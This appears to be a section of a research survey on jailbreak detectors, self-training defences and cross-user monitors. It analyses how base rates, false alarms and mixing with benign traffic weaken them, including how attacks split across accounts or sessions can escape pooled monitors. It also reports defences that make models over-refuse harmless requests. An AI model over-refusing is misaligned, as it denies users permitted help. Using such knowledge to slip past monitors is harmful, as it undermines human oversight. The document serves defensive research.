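The last column of the table is the detector's precision. When jailbreaks make up 0.1% of traffic, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces as many false alarms as there are real jailbreaks, so half of the stored examples are harmless prompts paired with refusals.

The proportion of real jailbreaks in the memory falls after the learning phase. Once the model refuses an attack, no more successful jailbreaks of that kind are stored, while false alarms keep adding harmless prompts at the same rate. After 100,000 requests at a share of 0.1%, the memory would hold 7 real jailbreaks and about 100 harmless prompts. Calculating precision from the share of attempts would overstate it, because the model now refuses most attempts and the detector correctly does not flag those refusals.

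The FPR is uncertain because 0.1% amounts to a single false alarm in a test with about 500 ordinary requests and 500 mostly refused attempts. The true rate could easily be 0.5%. With that FPR and a jailbreak share of 0.1%, only about 17% of the examples stored during the learning phase would be real jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues also took the ordinary test requests from the same collections as the harmless questions in the detector's training data. Tehabsim and colleagues found that detectors calibrated on curated prompts raise more false alarms on real users' prompts, and the same could happen to TIM.

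Each false alarm teaches the model to refuse a harmless request. It also teaches the classifier that a harmless answer is a jailbreak, which could cause more false alarms. The ordinary examples in each training step counteract both effects, but nobody seems to have measured how well they do this when false alarms make up most of the memory.

A test of TIM without its gist token gives some idea of the danger. In this version, the detector reads the last ordinary token at the model's final layer instead. Refusal training then changes the detector's input, and the detector raises more false alarms.

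| Test | Over-refusal, full TIM | Over-refusal, variant |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-Vicuna-13B | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| I-FSJ, Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| I-FSJ, Llama-3-8B | 0.2% | 19.7% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary requests that the variant wrongly uses for refusal training. The Llama-3 result fits this explanation well. The variant's TPR was 1.5% and its ASR 12.7%, which would mean that it caught about one of 65 successful jailbreaks. Yet the model learned to refuse most attacks and a fifth of ordinary requests, probably largely from false alarms. The Llama-2 result is weaker evidence, because the unmodified model already refused 5.5% of ordinary requests.

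The ablation changes both the token and the layer, so it can't separate their effects. It also uses an equal mixture of jailbreak attempts and ordinary requests. A lower jailbreak share would mean more ordinary requests for every real attack, and so more chances for the same error.

### Why TIM's time saving depends on the share

Under the I-FSJ attack, the unprotected Llama-2 model took 7.18 seconds per request on average. Adding TIM's detector alone raised this to 7.21 seconds, but the full system took 5.49 seconds, including 0.67 for training. A defence that trains itself can be faster than no defence because a refusal is much shorter than a harmful answer.

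The test had 520 attempts and 520 ordinary requests. Without the training time, TIM saved 7.21 − 4.82 = 2.39 seconds per request compared with running the detector alone. Only the attempts became shorter, and they made up half of the total, so the saving was about 4.8 seconds per attempt. At a share π, the average time per request therefore changes by roughly

0.03 − 4.8π seconds,

plus any training. The saving covers the cost of the detector only if the share is above about 0.6%. At a share of 0.1%, shorter answers save 0.005 seconds per request and the detector costs 0.03, so TIM makes the service slightly slower. It also saves less if the unprotected model already refuses many of the attempts.

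### What triggers an update

The idea of learning from a few observed attacks is older than TIM. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly, since no fixed defence had withstood every attack. They gave their system one example of each of six attack strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on each. Fine-tuning an input filter on these variations cut ASR by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on modified versions of them. Average ASR over both kinds of test was 12% with no variations and about 1.3% with the full set.

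In this design, the developer draws examples from traffic but chooses the training mixture, so a rare attack can have as many training examples as a common one. The share of jailbreaks in traffic therefore mainly affects how soon somebody notices the first example. Peng and colleagues assume that a later check can identify successful jailbreaks. They note that the approach suits harms that build up over many exchanges better than harms that a single answer can cause.

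More recent defences automate more of this process. Piet and colleagues retrain their detector every week on its own labels. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updates a small filter whenever a prompt looks unlike its training data. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) presents MAAG, which stores internal representations of past attacks and benign prompts and compares new prompts with them. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that keeps the model's weights unchanged and has the model write rules about the attacks that succeeded against it.

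| Defence | What triggers an update | What limits wrong examples | Mixture tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIM, Yu and colleagues | The detector flags an answer as harmful | Ordinary data in every update; detector separate from refusal training | Equal numbers; other shares in a plot |
| Weekly self-training, Piet and colleagues | A week passes | A month of human labels at the start; all older data stay in the training set | About 17% jailbreaks |
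| AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues | A prompt looks unlike the training data | A strict threshold for "unlike" | Updates from correctly flagged jailbreaks only |
| MAAG, Leng and colleagues | The system finishes checking a prompt | Other models simulate and check an answer; new entries wait in a separate short-term memory | Apparently attacks only in the main test; 50% to 91% harmful prompts in the other datasets |
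| Rule memory, Hu and Hooi | A judge finds that an attack succeeded | The prompt must also look like an attack; at most four rules per kind of attack | Attacks only, in batches of 20 |

None of these tests resembles traffic in which one request in a thousand is a jailbreak attempt. But the safeguards against wrong examples differ considerably, and some should work better than others in such traffic.

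### Training a detector on its own labels

Piet and colleagues start with a detector trained on one month of human-labelled prompts. Each week, the current detector labels all the new prompts. The researchers add these to everything collected so far, treat the labels as correct, and train a new detector.

Over the following nine months, this detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A detector retrained weekly on human labels did equally well, and one that stayed unchanged caught 95.8%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly gave the same true positive rate in the last month of data.

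The dataset contains about 90 jailbreaks and 450 benign prompts per week. If the published error rates hold, the detector adds about one wrong jailbreak label every two weeks, alongside roughly 180 correct ones. If jailbreaks made up only 0.1% of traffic, half of the new jailbreak labels would be wrong at the same error rates. A large service would still collect plenty of real jailbreaks, but the finding that the detector's own labels are as good as human labels comes from data in which nearly all of the detector's labels were correct.

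Other experiments in the paper suggest that the quality of the labels matters. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Setup | No retraining | Retraining on self-labels | Retraining on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, a smaller model | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Frozen model with a trainable final layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

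In two of the four setups, self-training did worse than leaving the detector unchanged. The differences are small, and Piet and colleagues ran most of these experiments only once. However, at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.3%, self-training raised the one-week detector's true-positive rate from 95.5% to 97.3%. Human labels helped much more than self-training in three of the four setups, so wrong labels were the main obstacle in those three, and a low jailbreak share would add more of them.

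When jailbreak attempts are a small share of traffic, examples labelled benign are almost all correct because there are few jailbreaks to mislabel, but many examples labelled as jailbreaks are false alarms. Training on these false alarms could make the detector flag a wider range of harmless requests.

### Novelty and second opinions

To decide which prompts to train on, AdaptiveGuard represents each one as a list of numbers and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data, adjusting for how widely such prompts usually vary. It treats a prompt as novel, and trains on it, if the smaller of the two distances exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts.

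This signal catches jailbreaks that hide a request in code or an obscure language, but benign requests can be unusual too. Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 prompts in ordinary wording. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%, which implies about 33 false flags, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. If jailbreaks made up 0.1% of traffic, only about 2.7% of the updates would come from them. Some of the other updates might do no harm, because two thirds of the ordinary prompts were openly harmful requests that the filter should block anyway.

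Yang and colleagues' learning test left this problem out. It updated the filter only on jailbreaks that the filter had correctly recognised as novel, which an operator can't do without already knowing which prompts are jailbreaks. In that test, the filter reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of 2 updates, though some attacks took up to 38.

A filter trained only on attacks could learn to flag everything, which would give it a perfect TPR. To check for this, Yang and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision and TPR, on 314 safe and 640 unsafe prompts in ordinary wording. AdaptiveGuard kept an F1 of about 85% after its updates, while a version that retrained all its weights instead of a LoRA adapter scored 80%.

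If this is F1 for the unsafe class, a filter that flagged every prompt would score

F1 = 2 × 640 / (640 + 954) = 80.3%.

The fully retrained version may therefore have learned to flag nearly everything. Even a filter with an F1 score of 85% could be flagging anywhere from none to about 70% of the safe prompts, depending on its TPR. AdaptiveGuard's F1 changed by at most 0.4 percentage points during the updates, which suggests that learning didn't make it much worse, but its FPR could have been high from the start.

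MAAG and the rule memory check the answer as well as the prompt before they learn from an exchange. After MAAG compares a prompt with its two memories, one model drafts an answer or refusal and another judges whether it was appropriate. New entries first go into a short-term memory that MAAG doesn't use for comparisons, and only new kinds of attack and high-quality examples move to long-term memory. Hu and Hooi's system updates its rule memory only when the prompt looks like an attack and the answer scores at least 7 out of 10 for harmfulness.

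Requiring two signs of an attack before creating a rule can greatly reduce the share of rules that come from benign requests. Suppose one check wrongly flags 1% of benign requests, the other wrongly flags 1% of the answers to them, and the errors are independent. Only 0.01% of benign requests would then produce a rule. If 0.1% of all requests were jailbreak attempts, and every attempt succeeded and both checks caught it, about 91% of new rules would come from real attacks. In practice the errors may well coincide, because Hu and Hooi use the same model for both checks.

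Even a memory built entirely from real attacks can increase over-refusal. Hu and Hooi tested their system on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The system refused 3.6% of the prompts with no rules in memory and 9.6% after learning from four kinds of attack, although they write in the abstract that over-refusal does not increase as the memory grows. They attribute the increase to the classifier, which mistakes phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. But these mistakes have no effect when the memory contains no rule to apply, so the rules contribute as well. The increase would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer such phrases than XSTest.

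MAAG also stores benign examples, which should reduce false alarms on familiar requests. But when jailbreak attempts are a small share of traffic, the benign memory could grow far larger than the attack memory. A larger memory is more likely to contain a close match for any prompt, including a jailbreak, so MAAG might begin to miss attacks. Leng and colleagues didn't vary the proportion of jailbreak to benign prompts. MAAG's accuracy and F1 in their main results are consistent with a test that had no benign prompts, in which case accuracy is the same as the true positive rate.

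### Quiet periods

During a period with no jailbreak attempts, TIM and the rule memory keep what they have learned, but every update they make is a mistake. If TIM has a false positive rate of 0.1%, a week with a million benign requests would add about 1,000 harmless prompts to its memory.

Weekly self-training runs even after a week with no attacks, when every new jailbreak label is wrong. Piet and colleagues keep the human-labelled month and every later week in the training set, which limits the damage. Their benchmark includes at least ten jailbreaks for every day, so they never tested a week without attacks.

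A service that receives few jailbreak attempts also gets no warning from its own traffic of attacks spreading elsewhere. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches outside sources for new jailbreak datasets, for example weekly or monthly, and adds the prompts to its knowledge base. This lets it prepare for an attack before receiving it, whatever the share of jailbreak attempts in its traffic. The defence also learns from its own traffic by storing prompts that its input check missed but its output check caught.

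### Bursts of a new attack

When a new jailbreak suddenly becomes popular, the number of successes depends on how long an update takes. In the experiments, TIM trains the model before the next request arrives. A large service handles many requests at once and may need to test new weights before using them. A script that sends one attempt every ten seconds makes 60 attempts in ten minutes and about 60,000 in a week. If the model can't yet refuse the attack, every attempt made before an update takes effect can succeed, and the defence may need more successes after that to learn.

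Hu and Hooi measured the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Flash in successive batches of 20 attacks. For each of four kinds of attack, the rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch. A burst is the easiest case for a defence that learns from its traffic, because many similar examples arrive within a short time. If the same 20 attacks arrived over several months, the defence would need the same number of failures to learn from, but it would stay vulnerable for most of that time.

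A burst is more dangerous for self-training because attacks the detector misses enter the training set as benign examples. The weekly retrained detector missed 91% of the unfamiliar AutoDAN prompts. If 1,000 such prompts arrived in a week, the next detector would train on about 910 of them labelled benign. Piet and colleagues tested AutoDAN separately and never included it in the retraining, so the effect on later detectors is unknown. They warn that self-training works only if attacks change gradually.

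As a supplement, they propose an "active monitor", which doesn't learn. When a prompt draws a harmful answer, the monitor separates the exploit from the harmful question and tries the exploit with ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five different types of harm, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. The monitor caught 40% of AutoDAN prompts and 59% of GCG prompts, more than four times as many as the retrained detector. Its false-positive rate of 1% makes it risky as an automatic source of labels, but analysts could check what it finds and add the confirmed jailbreaks to the training set.

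Two papers also describe defences with a check between an unusual event and an update. The guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) monitors live traffic for new forms of jailbreak and new kinds of harmful content, and it starts retraining only after confirming a failure. The detector in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) keeps its calibration fixed and raises an alarm when recent attacks no longer resemble any known source. The operator can then decide whether to recalibrate. Checking first is slower than updating after every flag, but false alarms alone can't retrain the defence.

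### Forgetting

A defence that learns a new attack may lose its protection against an older one. Yu and colleagues tested this by sending TIM 500 Figstep attacks, then 500 from MM-SafetyBench, then 500 from Figstep again. The attack success rate was 1.4% in the first stage, 6.6% in the second and 0% in the third. They conclude that TIM doesn't suffer from serious forgetting.

The order of the attacks makes this weak evidence. In the paper's transfer test, training on MM-SafetyBench alone lowered the attack success rate on Figstep to 0%, so the model could have forgotten everything it learned in the first stage and still refused every Figstep attack in the third. Starting and ending with MM-SafetyBench would be a better test, because training on Figstep gives little protection against it.

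Yang and colleagues trained a single filter on ten attacks in sequence and report that it caught 100% of each. They describe testing the filter on each attack after updating it on that attack, so the results don't show whether it still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth.

Piet and colleagues keep all the data to avoid forgetting, so the training set grows every week. Their benchmark has about 540 prompts a week, while a service with a million requests a day would add seven million. Discarding data can weaken the detector. When they retrained on only the half of the data that the detector was least certain about, the TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of the detector they never retrained. An operator could instead keep all the suspected jailbreaks and a sample of the benign prompts. The training mixture would then no longer depend directly on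 the jailbreak share, but it would still include benign prompts wrongly flagged as jailbreaks.

Some forgetting may be useful. Hu and Hooi's system removes duplicate rules and limits how many it keeps for each kind of attack, but it has no procedure for removing a rule when attackers stop using the method the rule describes. Such a rule no longer prevents jailbreaks but can still cause the model to refuse a harmless request.

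## What happens to a monitor that pools evidence across users?

Some misuse is hard to recognise in any single conversation. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that groups similar conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. The tool found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and concluded that they were coordinated. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.

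The share of jailbreak attempts in traffic changes how likely it is that a request flagged by a fixed detector is a jailbreak attempt, but not whether the detector flags a given attempt. The share can change both for a monitor that pools evidence across users, because the monitor has to find related attempts among the benign requests before it can judge them together.

More benign requests also produce more coincidences. In the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman imagine police who search for plotters by looking for pairs of people who stayed at the same hotel on two different days. With a billion people, 100,000 hotels and 1,000 days of records, about 250,000 pairs would match by chance. If there were ten real pairs of plotters, the police would have to investigate all those innocent pairs to find them. Doubling the number of people in the same hotels would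 quadruple the chance matches, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people.

### From one request to a group

The monitor built by Brown and colleagues scores each request from 0 to 1, adds it to a cluster of similar requests from all accounts, and calls a second language model if the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough. A standard monitor evaluates one conversation at a time and uses only the score. The pooled monitor finds the closest cluster by computing the inner product ⟨e, c⟩ between the request's embedding e and each cluster's centre c. This product is larger for more similar texts. Each request that joins a cluster shifts its centre slightly. The second model receives the request along with the cluster's most suspicious earlier entries.

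A cluster triggers a review when its k highest suspicion scores each pass a minimum and their sum passes a threshold. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none of them would have triggered alone. The second model is instructed to give more weight to a pattern that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one. In the final version, the monitor considers several nearby clusters, because one campaign can be split across them.

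The number of related attempts therefore matters as well as their share. Five attempts among 500 requests and 500 among 50,000 are both 1%, but if the attempts are related, the second case gives the monitor far more evidence. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor also flagged ordinary jailbreak attempts more often as related activity increased in other sessions, since people reuse variants of the same prompt. A burst of one popular jailbreak could therefore make a pooled monitor better at catching it, while a fixed detector would keep catching the same fraction of attempts.

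The clusters also keep the computation manageable. With ten times as many earlier conversations, regrouping them all for each new request would take about a hundred times as much work. Comparing the request only with the cluster centres takes work roughly proportional to the number of clusters.

### Ten or a hundred benign conversations for each harmful one

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 attacks, each a cybersecurity task split into innocent-looking pieces. They inserted the attacks at random into recorded coding-agent and web-chat sessions, and repeated the test with five samples of benign traffic. Benign conversations outnumbered harmful ones either 10 to 1 or 100 to 1, so about 9% or 1% of conversations were harmful.

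Recall in the table is the fraction of campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The last column applies each false-positive rate to a stream with 272 harmful conversations, the number in an example from Brown and colleagues.

| Benign per harmful conversation | Monitor | Recall | FPR | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% | 74 of 2,720 |
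| 10 | Pooled | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% | 64 to 84 of 2,720 |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% | 400 of 27,200 |
| 100 | Pooled | 65.8% | 1.47% | 400 of 27,200 |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% | 2,450 of 27,200 |
| 100 | Pooled | 85.0% | 4.30% | 1,170 of 27,200 |

To catch 85% of campaigns at 100 to 1, the standard monitor has to refuse about twice as many benign conversations as the pooled one. The pooled monitor still refuses 1,170 benign conversations at that setting, so at most 19% of the conversations it interrupts are harmful.

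Brown and colleagues measure time to detection as the number of turns an attacker completes before the monitor flags a harmful one. They report it only for the 100-to-1 mixture, where the pooled monitor took 25.4 turns at 85.0% recall and the standard monitor took 37.2 turns at 68.3% recall. They label this measure TTD₉₉, presumably the 99th percentile, so a typical campaign would be caught sooner. A missed campaign counts at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns.

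The paper doesn't report latency separately for the two mixtures. For about 99% of requests, the pooled monitor took little longer than the standard one, and the slower requests were mainly those sent to the second model. Across all runs, stored data grew in proportion to the number of clusters. The latency of the slowest requests also tended to rise, but less regularly, because the fraction of requests sent to the second model differed between runs.

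Brown and colleagues conclude that the pooled monitor's advantage persists but narrows as benign traffic grows. The gap between the two monitors is 6 to 12 percentage points at 10 to 1 and about 11 points at 100 to 1, but these figures are hard to compare because the false-positive rates differ. It is easier to compare the pooled monitor's own recall at the two ratios. Its recall was 81% to 87% at 10 to 1. At the same false-positive rates, a straight line between its two settings at 100 to 1 gives a recall of about 72% to 77%.

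Increasing benign traffic tenfold therefore seems to have lowered the pooled monitor's recall by about ten points. This estimate is rough because each of the 50 attacks counts for two points and the true curve probably lies somewhat above the straight line. A standard monitor's error rates shouldn't depend on the mix of benign and attack traffic, so any recall the pooled monitor loses reduces its lead over the standard one.

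### Why more benign traffic weakens the evidence

Brown and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the monitor's design suggests some explanations. When benign traffic grows, some of the new conversations join existing clusters. The sum of a cluster's highest suspicion scores can then rise by chance, even if every conversation in it is benign.

Suppose 2% of benign conversations look suspicious, independently of one another, and a cluster needs three suspicious conversations to trigger a review. A cluster of 10 benign conversations has about a 0.09% chance of reaching three, while a cluster of 100 has a 32% chance. The operator can prevent most of these reviews by requiring more suspicious conversations, but the monitor would miss campaigns that produce only a few.

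Benign conversations can also hide evidence of an attack. The second model reads only the most suspicious entries in a cluster, and the pieces of a split attack look fairly harmless. The more benign conversations a cluster contains, the more of them will happen to look worse than those pieces. Benign conversations also shift the cluster's centre towards themselves, so later pieces of the attack may join a different cluster.

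*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives some evidence that benign material can hide an attack from the model that reads the pooled record. A language model caught 23 of 26 attacks when it read a full log of harmful and benign sessions, and 25 when it read only the 50 entries that a separate program ranked most suspicious. The full logs fitted easily into the model's context window, so missing text can't explain the difference. However, the difference is only two attacks, and the model's instructions also differed between the two tests.

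### False alarms per cluster

Benign traffic on new topics forms new clusters, any of which the monitor could wrongly flag. In a hypothetical example, one jailbreak campaign forms a single cluster, which the monitor has an 80% chance of flagging. The monitor also flags 0.5% of benign clusters, regardless of how many there are.

| Benign clusters | Expected false alarms | Expected correct alarms | Precision |
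|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.8 | 0.16% |

The monitor classifies individual clusters equally well in every row. To keep the expected number of false alarms at 0.5, the operator would need a false-positive rate of 0.005% per cluster with 10,000 benign clusters and 0.0005% with 100,000.

Clustering reduces the number of alarms the operator has to investigate. If a million benign conversations form 10,000 clusters, a false-positive rate of 0.5% gives 50 false alarms, compared with 5,000 if the monitor checked each conversation separately at the same rate. But if each cluster holds 100 conversations and the operator blocks every conversation in a flagged cluster, those 50 false alarms still block 5,000 conversations. Brown and colleagues' monitor decides on one request at a time, so a suspicious cluster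 doesn't automatically block everyone in it.

The false-positive rate per request can stay constant when the share of attacks in traffic changes. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) varied the traffic from 5 to 50 benign queries per attack query, and the rate stayed at about 4%.

### Shares below 1%

A share of 1% falls between the two jailbreak rates given earlier for public chat logs, 0.27% of prompts (Piet and colleagues) and 1.75% of opening messages (ToxicChat). But those figures cover many kinds of jailbreak, and campaigns split across accounts are probably much rarer. For comparison, Anthropic's safeguard against weapons-related requests flagged 0.05% of queries, including false alarms.

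Brown and colleagues tested their monitor on at most 100 benign conversations per harmful one. Traffic contains about 370 benign requests per jailbreak attempt when attempts make up 0.27% of it, and about 2,000 when they make up 0.05%. If the monitor kept its false-positive rate of 1.47% at the 0.05% share, it would refuse about 29 benign conversations for every harmful one in the traffic. Its recall at that share is unknown but would probably be lower than 65.8%, because recall fell as the ratio of benign to harmful conversations rose from 10:1 to 100:1.

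Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested smaller shares on a related problem, in which a group of accounts collects a model's answers to train a copy of it. The monitor looks for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way. Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts and 1,640 queries and reduced its share, measured in accounts, by adding ordinary accounts from WildChat.

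In one run, the monitor caught 97% of campaigns when they made up 20% of accounts, 75% when they made up 5%, 28% at 2% and 5% at 0.5%. In another, it caught all of them at 20% and none at 0.5%. These results are optimistic, because Khilar set the thresholds using the test data, which an operator couldn't do.

When Khilar scored the campaign's accounts directly, they passed the threshold at every population size, so the campaign remained unusual enough to detect. The monitor failed because it selected the wrong accounts to score. Ordinary users also form groups, for example when many students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and in a larger population some of these groups stood out more than the campaign.

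Khilar also derives how high the threshold should be if benign groups are independent. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a given week at α, with an average of ν benign groups per week, the threshold τ must satisfy

P(score of a benign group > τ) ≈ α/ν.

With α = 1% and 1,000 benign groups, only one benign group in 100,000 may score above the threshold. Khilar's data didn't fit this model, however. The threshold for the main score stayed roughly constant as the population grew, so detection fell because the monitor chose the wrong group rather than because the threshold rose.

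Scoring up to 20 groups instead of one largely solved the selection problem. This version found 93% to 100% of campaigns even at a share of 0.5%, again with thresholds set on the test data. With thresholds set from other data, the best method had a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of the intended 1%. Examining more groups makes it more likely that the campaign is among them, but also that a benign group passes the threshold.

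Dividing the population into small sections didn't help either. When each section contained only one of the campaign's accounts, every detector failed in all 352 tests, because there was no evidence from the campaign's other accounts to pool. Khilar found no detector with both useful recall and an acceptable false-alarm rate when the campaign held 2.5% or less of accounts, and estimates that 50 accounts would be 0.05% of a service with 100,000.

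Brown and colleagues' monitor may work better when jailbreak attempts are a small share of traffic because it also scores how harmful each request looks, whereas Khilar's relies on similarity between accounts' queries. But Khilar built the large populations from different weeks of the year, which removes many of the innocent groups that form within a single week, so a real service of the same size could be harder to monitor.

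Information from outside the queries can help the monitor find a campaign's accounts. Khilar gave the monitor the campaign's size and 30% of its accounts, which payment or network records might identify in practice. The monitor then recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts.

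## How should a threshold be chosen when the share is unknown?

Every detector needs a threshold, and so do the learning defences and pooled monitors that rely on a detector. An operator who knew the jailbreak share and the harm done by each kind of mistake could calculate the best threshold. Operators usually know neither exactly, so they need a policy that works tolerably over a range of shares.

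### Expected cost

Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, compare classifiers by their expected cost. If C_miss is the cost of failing to flag an attempt and C_false is the cost of flagging a benign request, the average cost per request is

cost = π × (1 − TPR) × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × C_false.

C_miss is smaller than the harm of a successful jailbreak, because the model refuses some unflagged attempts. If it refuses 60% of them, C_miss is 40% of that harm. C_false depends on what happens after a prompt is flagged.

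The formula implies a rule for single requests. Suppose that a request's score is L times as common among attempts as among benign requests. Flagging the request lowers the expected cost when

L > (1 − π)/π × C_false/C_miss.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, L has to exceed 0.99 at a share of 1% and 9.99 at a share of 0.1%. The threshold is about ten times higher at the lower share because there are about ten times as many benign requests per attempt. An operator should therefore flag a request with L = 5 when the share is 1% but let it through when the share is 0.1%.

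The best threshold depends on the share and the costs only through the product of the odds of an attempt and the cost ratio. A tenfold error in either therefore shifts the threshold by the same amount. Few operators could justify a cost ratio to within a factor of ten, so the best threshold would remain uncertain even with a perfect estimate of π.

This example compares three thresholds for the earlier detector. The original threshold has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. The other two have invented error rates. The loose one has a TPR of 99.9% and an FPR of 10%, and the strict one has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%. The table shows the expected loss over 10,000 requests, measured in false alarms, when one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms.

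| Jailbreak share | Loose | Middle | Strict | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 5,090 | 20,009 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 599 | 2,010 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 150 | 210 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 105 | 30 | 100 |

The middle threshold costs the least of the three when jailbreak attempts make up between about 0.06% and 1.8% of traffic. The loose threshold costs less above that range, and the strict one costs less below it. At a share of 0.01%, the middle threshold costs slightly more than having no detector, although it catches 95% of attempts.

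### A fixed false-positive budget

Many operators and researchers set a limit on the FPR and choose the threshold that gives the highest TPR within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion. It requires neither π nor a value for the harm a miss does. An ordinary user's chance of a false alarm also stays the same when other people start attacking the service.

A budget is useful when a miss would be extremely harmful. If a miss is as harmful as 100,000 false alarms and attempts make up 0.1% of traffic, the threshold for L is about 0.01. The operator should then flag every request except those whose scores are at least 100 times as common among benign requests as among attempts. Few operators would run a public chatbot that way, and a budget prevents it.

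But choosing a budget amounts to guessing the share and the costs. An FPR of 1% is the best of the three settings only if the share is between 0.06% and 1.8%, given the assumed costs. That range spans a factor of 30, so a rough guess may be good enough. If the share is 0.01%, however, the cost is 105, compared with 30 at the strict threshold. The budget also holds only for benign traffic that resembles the calibration set, as Tehabsim and colleagues showed in tests on real users' prompts.

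### Adjusting to an estimated share

An operator can instead estimate the share and move the threshold accordingly. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, do this for classifiers that output probabilities. With two classes, their correction is

new odds = detector's odds × (odds of an attempt in the traffic)/(odds of an attempt in the training data).

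If a detector trained on a balanced set gives a request a 90% probability of being a jailbreak attempt, the odds are 9 to 1. In traffic where attempts make up 0.1% of requests, the odds fall to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. At a share of 1%, the probability would be about 8%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile above a probability of 1/101, or just under 1%, so the operator would flag this request only at the 1% share.

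When the new share is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the detector's outputs using expectation–maximisation (EM). The method starts with the training share as its estimate and corrects every output with the formula. The average of the corrected outputs becomes the next estimate, and the two steps repeat until the estimate settles.

One test used artificial data and a neural network trained on 500 examples of each of two classes. When the true share of one class in the test data was 10%, expectation-maximisation (EM) estimated 14.7% on average over ten runs. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the classifier's known error rates, estimated 18.1%. Although the EM estimate was rather poor, adjusting the classifier with it raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, most of the way to the 94.0% that knowing the true share would have given.

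Jailbreak traffic is a harder case because its share is small. Overestimating a true share of 0.1% by 4.7 percentage points would give an estimate of 4.8%. The operator would then switch to the loose threshold and incur a loss of 1,000 instead of 150. Saerens and colleagues didn't test shares below 10%, and their method assumes label shift.

Adjustment works best when that assumption roughly holds, for instance when benign traffic drops at the weekend or a familiar jailbreak becomes more popular. If the share rises because of a new prompt that the detector mostly misses, the estimated share hardly changes and the threshold stays too high.

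Ordinary users may also object to the policy because other people's attacks can raise their risk of a false alarm. If a wave of attacks makes the operator switch from the middle threshold to the loose one, a harmless request becomes ten times as likely to be flagged.

### The minimax threshold

The minimax threshold minimises the cost at the worst possible share, so the operator doesn't have to estimate π. For any threshold, the expected cost changes in a straight line from FPR × C_false when there are no attempts to (1 − TPR) × C_miss when every request is an attempt. Making the two ends equal,

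FPR × C_false = (1 − TPR) × C_miss,

gives the same cost at every share. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) calls such a test an equalizer rule.

The loose threshold meets this condition. Its FPR of 10% costs 0.10 per benign request, and its miss rate of 0.1% costs 0.001 × 100 = 0.10 per attempt, so the average is 0.10 whatever the mixture. The middle threshold costs

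0.05 × 100 × π + 0.01 × (1 − π) = 0.01 + 4.99π

per request. That is about 0.015 at a share of 0.1%, and it stays below 0.10 until the share reaches about 1.8%.

If 0.1% of a million requests are jailbreak attempts, the minimax threshold misses 1 attempt and flags 99,900 benign requests. The middle threshold misses 50 attempts and flags 9,990 benign requests. The minimax threshold therefore adds more than 1,800 false alarms for each extra attempt it catches, although the operator would accept only 100. At this share, the minimax threshold is no better than having no detector, and at lower shares it is worse.

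Minimax suits a service whose traffic could consist largely of attacks. With these error rates, the loose threshold has a lower expected loss than the middle one whenever attacks make up more than 1.8% of traffic. At a share of 50%, the loss per request is 0.10 for the loose threshold and about 2.5 for the middle one. But in both hand-checked counts from public chat logs, the share was below 1.8%.

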